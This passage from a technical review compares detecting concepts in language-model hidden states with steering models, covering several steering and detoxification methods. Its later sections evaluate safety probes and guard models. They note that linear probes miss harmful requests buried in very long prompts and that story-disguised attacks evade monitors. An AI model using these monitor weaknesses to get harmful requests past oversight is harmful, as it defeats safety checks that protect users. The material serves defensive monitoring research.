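These measurements also test the simple version of reuse, which the angle alone couldn't test. If later layers used the detector's score to produce the concept, the detector should steer better than the mean difference, because a push along the detector raises that score more than an equally long push along the mean difference. The ratio is one divided by the cosine of the angle between them. In the original runs, that cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long along the detector. By this rough calculation, the detector should have steered at least nearly three times as well as the mean difference, but at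 best it steered equally well.

Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering effects much better when they assumed instead that only the part of a push along the mean difference matters. Across the 14 directions they tested, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for Gemma, and for intermediate directions on sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so other parts of the push have some effect too. Still, the later layers seem to respond to something closer to the mean difference than to the best detector's score. Both calculations assume that pushes are small and that their effects are proportional to their size.

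In a third experiment, on whether a model could answer a trivia question, the two directions performed more similarly. Among wrong answers that changed when the model tried again, steering along the mean difference turned 44% into abstentions in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, beyond those that occurred without steering. Steering along the detector's direction turned 32%, 28% and 18% into abstentions. The label here was close to the behaviour itself, because the model had already abstained on most of the questions labelled unanswerable.

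Detectors also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps fitted to neutral text to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the others. The detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the mean-difference steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts poorly.

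### Recognising an invented country and declining to answer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) describe a larger gap in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

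Galeone and colleagues then compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that produces refusals. The cosine between them was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. They built both from the output vectors of hand-picked words:

| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

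The word lists for the two directions overlap. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", but one promotes "It" while the other suppresses it. If all the words' output vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11, so the figure of 0.12 may reflect the lists more than the model. The same lists would give a similar number in any model, which could explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). Galeone and colleagues instead conclude from this stability that pretraining fixes the geometry.

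A second detection direction, the mean difference between hidden states for invented and real entities, is better evidence because it doesn't involve chosen words. It detected invented entities perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less often instead of more often.

However, a model could recognize that a question is about something invented and use that information, through several layers of computation, to decide to refuse, without the two sharing a common direction. Llama 3.2 1B seems to do this. It refused every question about an invented entity and answered questions about real ones, although the cosine between its two directions was only 0.20. Galeone and colleagues interpret this as evidence that detection and action are independent faculties. But, as they acknowledge, the model couldn't refuse so selectively unless information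 about which entities were invented somehow influenced the refusal.

The "failed control" in the title is also too strong, because adding the hand-picked detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In a smaller test with 20 invented entities, the refusal rate was 60% without steering, 85% with the detection direction, 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, and 90% with a mixture rotated 15° from detection towards refusal. Twenty questions are too few to distinguish the three directions. In a larger test on new questions, the mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. Galeone and colleagues compared the mixture only with no steering, so this test doesn't show that the rotation helped.

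Their contrasting example is output format. Gemma always put code-block markers around JSON, a common data format. Subtracting the marker's output vector from that of an opening brace gave a direction that separated output with markers from output without them. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time. But a second direction, built from hidden states with and without markers, was nearly perpendicular to the first. The cosine between the two separately built directions was therefore close to zero, even though the behaviour is easy to steer.

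Galeone and colleagues conclude from this that the cosine does not predict steerability. They suggest checking whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction does so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish this as a general test, and format is a nearly trivial case, since detecting it at that point amounts to predicting the next token.

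### The same push in different contexts

So far, each concept has had one best direction for steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the best direction depends heavily on the context. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words associated with it. When a small push v changes the hidden state, the total changes by approximately

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

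The matrix J converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the tokens' logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The vector r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors have separate meanings:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output at all.
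- Responsiveness, σ(r), is how easily the concept's total probability can change in this context.
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is how well the changes favour the concept's words over others.

A small push raises the probability of a concept's words most when their combined probability is one half. If the push adds δ to the logit of every bird word, their total probability P rises by about δP(1 − P), which is 0.25δ when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when P is 0.01. The log odds rise by δ in both cases. This part of the dependence on context is therefore compatible with reuse, and we would expect it if steering adds a fixed amount to a concept's log odds, as Bigelow and colleagues propose. It may also help explain why Sadeghi and Becker's steering turned many changeable wrong answers into abstentions but only 2% to 5% of the confident ones.

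Variation in alignment is harder to reconcile with a single direction for each concept. Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, and calculated the direction that would best promote each concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for one concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular, and in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. The method of calculation could partly explain this, since quite different directions can promote the same words. But directions taken from another context also worked worse, with at most 40% of the local direction's alignment and less than 10% in early layers.

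In one example, Shafran and Geva use the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". A push towards "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the final prediction when applied at the earlier word "green" as when applied at the end. The final position had more capacity, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word. How well the same vector for "green" produces the word can therefore depend on where in the prompt it is applied.

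They then steered with mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the results by the three factors. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept's words by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering made the words less likely, so a steering vector that works well on average can have the opposite effect in many places. The formula guarantees the direction of these results as long as the approximation holds, so the informative finding is how much the factors vary in ordinary text.

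Shafran and Geva used capacity to improve probes. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average, then trained a linear probe using only those directions. These "causal probes" steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Much of this gain only makes up for the weakness of ordinary probes, since the causal probes often steered no better than the mean difference, which requires no knowledge of capacity. The small loss in detection matters more for reuse, because it means that directions with a strong influence on the output contain nearly enough information to detect the concept. But a probe can also detect a lot from 128 arbitrary dimensions, so the natural comparison is with random subspaces of the same size.

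### Which kinds of reuse remain possible

Sadeghi and Becker's results are strong evidence against the most literal form of reuse, in which the best linear detector of a concept at one layer is also what later layers use to produce the concept. But the results are consistent with at least three other possibilities.

A model may use separate computations to detect a concept and to produce it. The perpendicular directions in Galeone and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with a model that turns the result of detection into a refusal over several layers. Complete separation makes it harder to explain why ReFT-r1 found single directions that could both detect and produce a concept, or why features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose as detectors could steer the model.

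Another possibility is that the model uses the same information as the best detector but weights it differently. In the two-coordinate example, later layers might give both coordinates equal weight, while the best detector relies almost entirely on the less noisy one. This possibility fits Sadeghi and Becker's results best. If it is correct, the classifier a model uses when it writes is less accurate than the best one an experimenter can fit to the same hidden states, unless later layers remove the noise in some other way.

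Finally, the model may reuse its detector differently depending on context. A topic mentioned two sentences ago could affect the output through a different direction than a topic the model is about to name, as in the example with the boxes. If so, steering with one fixed vector or one fixed set of clamped units would underestimate how much the model uses the concept.

As with clamped units, separating these possibilities requires a removal test. An experimenter could take passages about a concept such as birds and remove the variation along the best detector, then along the mean difference, then along the local directions that Shafran and Geva calculate, keeping the side effects equal each time. If the model still wrote about birds without the detector's direction but stopped without one of the others, that would show that it relies on that other direction to produce the concept.

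## How internal and external methods compare in quality, cost and coverage

An engineer can choose a control method without knowing which direction a model relies on, by comparing how well the text reads, what resources the method needs and which concepts it covers. Suau and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their 2022 paper, where they ran FUDGE and the word-list version of PPLM on the same gender experiment as self-conditioning.

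All three methods guided GPT-2 Medium on the same 1,037 prompts. Suau and colleagues used the original GPT to measure the perplexity of each method's text at the point where the pronouns reached parity.

| Method | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | 10th to 90th percentile | Median perplexity at parity, "man" | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 69.5 | 63.4–71.7 | 64.6 | 63.5–65.0 |
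| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.8–92.5 | 83.3 | 81.6–129.1 |
| PPLM, word list | 288.2 | 202.2–502.4 | 262.5 | 153.8–411.5 |

Self-conditioning's worst prompt had a perplexity of 80.4, which is better than FUDGE's median. PPLM hardly reached parity in any useful sense, because it closed the gap between "he" and "she" by making both very unlikely. FUDGE tended to repeat its keyword. At parity, the probability that it wrote "woman" or "man" exceeded 0.9, while under self-conditioning that probability stayed close to the unmodified model's.

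The comparison was unfair to FUDGE and PPLM because each received a one-word list, "woman" or "man". Both methods made that noun more likely, at once or later in the text, and changed the pronouns only as a side effect. Self-conditioning chose its units from at least 100 labelled sentences about women or men, many of which probably contain "she" or "he". A fair comparison would use a discriminator trained on the same sentences, or at least a list that includes the pronouns. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that a richer list might improve the other methods, but say it isn't obvious how to compile one.

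Their samples for "football" show the same difference. With 20 units clamped, GPT-2 Large wrote that unicorns had "become experts at football". FUDGE's text placed the unicorns "about a football field away from the nearest village", which includes the only word on its list but isn't about football. The experiment therefore compares steering by concept with steering by keyword, so it doesn't show that an internal classifier is better than an external one.

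The differences in speed and training requirements are easier to interpret. Self-conditioning took about 37 seconds to find the expert units for a concept with a GPU, or 113 seconds without one. It then generated text about as fast as FUDGE and 7.3 times as fast as PPLM. FUDGE's discriminator needed ten million training sentences, but it only has to be trained once and can be reused with new word lists and other models, while self-conditioning needs a new search for each.

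### A classifier made from two likelihoods

A prompt can take the place of the labelled sentences, the word list and the trained discriminator. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives

p(c|x) = p(c) · p(x|c) / p(x)

Suppose a user puts "The following text is about birds" before a text x. The probability the model gives x after this prompt can approximate p(x|c), where c is the concept of being about birds, and the probability it gives x without the prompt is p(x). If p(c) is fixed, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) ranks texts in the same order as p(c|x).

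The same calculation works for single words. In the earlier example, "sparrow" had a probability of 0.10 in bird text and 0.0208 overall, a ratio of about 4.8. Multiplying by the prior probability of 0.2 gives 0.96, the estimate that an accurate external discriminator would return.

Classifier-free guidance, a technique that began in image generation, raises this ratio to a power:

p(w) ∝ p(w|s) · [p(w|s,c) / p(w|s)]^γ

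Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the prompt. In the example, "sparrow" is twice as likely as "the" when γ is 1 and 9.6 times as likely when γ is 2. As with GeDi's exponent, the result is no longer a sample from p(x|c) when γ is above 1.

Self-debiasing, a method from 2021, uses the ratio to avoid a concept. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as prompting the model with a description of unwanted text, such as "sexist" or "violent", and suppressing the words the model then assigns high probability. A negative γ in the formula has roughly this effect. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) uses a toxic version of the model instead of a prompt and ranks candidate words by their probabilities under it.

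*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) classifies self-debiasing as self-guidance, and FUDGE, GeDi and PPLM as methods with auxiliary modules. The distinction is small for GeDi, which compares likelihoods as self-debiasing does, but takes them from a small model trained for the purpose.

The implicit classifier can be inaccurate because a prompted model might not match the true p(x|c). If the prompt about birds raised the probability of "sparrow" to a hypothetical 0.15 instead of 0.10, the formula would give 0.2 × 0.15 / 0.0208, or 1.44, which can't be a probability. A prompt may also make the words it contains more likely. The method needs no labels or access to hidden states, but the model has to process each text twice, with and without the prompt.

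### A linear classifier on the model's own states

Ko and colleagues' method, SASA, fits a linear classifier to the language model's final hidden states. They ran about two million human-labelled comments through the model and computed the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average states of non-toxic and toxic text. Apart from their scale, these are the weights of the best linear detector from the previous section. For each likely next word, SASA measures how far on the non-toxic side the text would be with that word added, and raises the word's score accordingly. A setting β controls the strength of this adjustment.

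The best detectors steered the model poorly when Sadeghi and Becker added them to the hidden states. This weakness doesn't affect SASA, because SASA uses the detector to score candidate words and doesn't change the hidden states.

Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD, an external method that scores candidate words with a separately trained reward model. They used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of 25 continuations per prompt, then averaged the highest score from each prompt. The table pairs settings with similar perplexity.

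| Model and prompts | RAD: toxicity (perplexity) | SASA: toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | 0.114 (10.05) | 0.191 (10.16) |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic prompts | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.188 (7.01) |
| Llama 2 7B, prompts that tend to elicit toxic text | 0.481 (7.33) | 0.426 (7.20) |

On non-toxic prompts, RAD's external reward model gave less toxic text than SASA at the same fluency. Ko and colleagues emphasise that SASA reached the lowest toxicity on GPT-2 Large, 0.083, but its perplexity was then 12.12, higher than any of RAD's. On the harder prompts, SASA did better than RAD, though only at the strongest settings. It also did better than self-debiasing on these prompts, with a toxicity of 0.267 compared with 0.380 for GPT-2 Large, at a perplexity of about 15.

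Generation with GPT-2 Large took 2.1 hours without guidance, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with RAD. However, Ko and colleagues measured these times without storing and reusing RAD's earlier computations, which its design allows.

"Self-detoxification" refers only to the classifier's inputs, which are the model's own hidden states; human labels determine what counts as toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, was responsible for both the labelled comments and the classifier used to score the results, so the improvement might be smaller if measured another way.

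### Building the concept units in

Suau and colleagues search for concept units in a finished model, whereas a concept-bottleneck model is trained with a unit assigned to each concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added two parallel layers to Llama 3 8B, just before the step that predicts the next token. One layer has a unit for each concept, trained on labels to detect it. The other has ordinary units for all the other information used in the prediction.

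With this design, the model may also encode the concept in the ordinary units and bypass the labelled ones. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to find the concept in the ordinary units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

To test control over the generated text, they set one concept's unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text had the concept. They also trained a version without the opposing classifier.

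| Texts (number of concepts) | Detection accuracy, full method | Detection accuracy, no opposing classifier | Control, full method | Control, no opposing classifier | Control expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| News (4) | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% | 7% |

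This clearly shows that a unit can detect a concept almost perfectly without having much control over the text. The two versions detect equally well, but the concept units have much less influence when the ordinary units can carry the same information. Sun and colleagues describe control without the opposing classifier as close to random, which is fair for film reviews but too strong for the other three, where control was well above chance.

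The full method also raised the perplexity of the generated text compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 6.6 to 13.0 for Yelp reviews and from 12.5 to 18.3 for news, though perplexity fell slightly for encyclopedia topics. Sun and colleagues consider differences of this size unimportant, because the perplexity of text that lacks fluency can reach about 500. Coverage is the more serious limit, because engineers have to choose the concepts before training and train again to add one.

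### Choosing between lines of reasoning

A hidden-state classifier can also choose between attempts at a problem. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier on the hidden states of Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons by updating those states repeatedly, 32 times by default, before it writes an answer. The classifier predicts from the sequence of states whether the answer will be correct. Its AUROC was close to 1.0 on simple arithmetic problems and about 0.8 on Python tasks.

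Their method samples several sequences of states, z, for a question x and accepts each with a probability that depends on the classifier's score, r. Accepted sequences follow the distribution

π(z|x) · exp(r(x,z)/β), rescaled to sum to one

where π(z|x) is the model's own distribution over the sampled sequences. This is the same product as in reward-guided decoding, applied to hidden states instead of words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 38.5%, while taking the most common of several answers gave only 33.3%.

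On the simple arithmetic problems, where the classifier was almost perfect, accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 53.8%. This may be because a classifier can reach a high AUROC by recognising which problems the model can solve. Choosing between attempts helps only when some attempts at the same problem succeed and others fail.

Selecting among a model's attempts can succeed where steering the model fails, because selection requires only that better attempts score higher. Nwadike and colleagues added correctness directions to their transformer's states and got no consistent benefit. Du and colleagues instead leave the states unchanged, as did Gekhman and colleagues, who used a classifier to choose among finished answers.

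### Probes and separate moderation classifiers

Many recent comparisons of internal and external classifiers come from content moderation, where the task is to detect a concept rather than write about it. A company can send each message to a separate guard model or run a probe on the hidden states that its main model already computes.

Probes need far less computation than external discriminators. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that might lead to serious harm, while using about a millionth of the computation. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86 at detecting harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a guard model with eight billion parameters, scored 76.85.

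*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, on the task of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The external classifiers were Gemini models prompted to detect these requests. The overall error gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised in a story | False alarms on very long prompts |
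|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| Best probe trained on short prompts | 2.50% | 1.7% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| Standard attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, their best probe comes slightly behind Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide, so the three may be about equally good. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

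The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. One harmful request hidden among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead, as max-pooling does for expert units, solves this problem, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe of this kind raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. The best probe averages over short windows during training and takes maxima when in use.

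Kramár and colleagues combined the two types, using the probe for the clear cases and sending the remaining 8% to Flash. This gave a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars again overlap.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

Much of a probe's apparent advantage can come from training on examples similar to the test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) compared a mean-difference probe with guard models at deciding whether a described case broke a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The probe, trained on examples from the same dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.952. The guard models had not seen such examples, and Qwen3Guard reached 0.908, WildGuard 0.875 and Llama Guard 3 0.749.

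When Sadhu and colleagues built the probe only from other datasets, its AUROC on these cases fell to 0.783. That is above Llama Guard 3 but well below the other two guards, although the experiments used slightly different protocols. Across 11 datasets that the probe hadn't seen, it averaged 0.728, the same as a classifier that only counts words. When it was built without any examples from the same broad field (safety or regulation), it did no better than chance.

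*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) made the test harder in another way, by pairing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. For example, one request might ask how to spread a malicious program and the other how to analyse it after an attack. Probes on five models had separated ordinary harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but scored between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 of these pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

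Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also did worse on the pairs, so the problem isn't specific to hidden states. Probes trained on matched pairs learned the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried this. So the hidden states contained the information, but probes trained on broader examples had learned to detect something closer to a dangerous topic.

Neither type of classifier handled a newly stated rule well. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.95. The guard model LPG receives the rule and can usually identify the relevant clause. But when the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

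A further test used cases that can only be judged by considering the rule and the facts together. A general language model that had to answer in one token scored an AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance. The same model reached 0.849 when it could reason step by step, though that run covered only a fifth of the cases.

### Why a good monitor doesn't establish reuse

Like other probing results, the moderation results show only that the hidden states contain the information, because nobody changed those states to see what happened to the text. SASA and the method of Du and colleagues do affect the output, but only from outside, by changing the scores of words or choosing between attempts.

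Two of the five models in Schwarz's study support this distinction. Other developers had modified them to change how they refuse requests, yet their hidden states still separated ordinary harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. Schwarz didn't test the unmodified versions, so his results can't show whether the modification made harmfulness harder to read from the hidden states.

The comparison with FUDGE and PPLM is closer to a test of reuse, because Suau and colleagues changed the units themselves. Their method's more fluent text could come from the natural mechanism they propose, or from the different inputs the methods received, since a method that aims at "she" through the word "woman" has to steer the text more strongly.

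### Conditions that favour each approach

The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. Clamping units and running probes require the model's hidden states, while FUDGE, GeDi and likelihood ratios need only its next-token probabilities. If a service returns only text, the remaining option is a separate classifier. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a separate guard model, adds that a probe can't screen a message before the main model has started to process it. For a company that runs its own model, however, a probe requires almost no extra computation.

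For a rare attribute, it matters how many labelled examples a method needs. Suau and colleagues used as few as 100 positive sentences, Sadhu and colleagues' probe can work with ten pairs from each source, and a prompt needs none. Prompting is also worth trying first because it beat the steering methods in Wu and colleagues' tests. These methods all depend on the model already representing the attribute in an accessible form. When it doesn't, as seemed true of metre and rhyme in GPT-2's last layer, a separately trained discriminator is the better choice, especially if a program can label the examples. Detecting an attribute defined by a new written rule may require a language model that can reason about the rule before answering.

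A company that serves several models can use one text-based classifier for all of them. It has to find probes and expert units again for each model, although this can be quick. Sadhu and colleagues recalibrated their probe with ten pairs on nine models and several fine-tuned versions, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. They criticize guard models for staying fixed when the main model changes, but a classifier that reads only text may not need to change.

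An independent check requires a classifier that played no part in producing the text. Bing and Shao's search satisfied the classifiers that guided it without producing the intended attributes, so a high score from the guiding classifier is poor evidence of success. A second probe on the same model is only partly independent, because it can't detect a property that the model doesn't represent. A separate model avoids that dependence but can still make the same mistakes. For example, Sadhu and colleagues' probe and LPG both largely ignored the rule.
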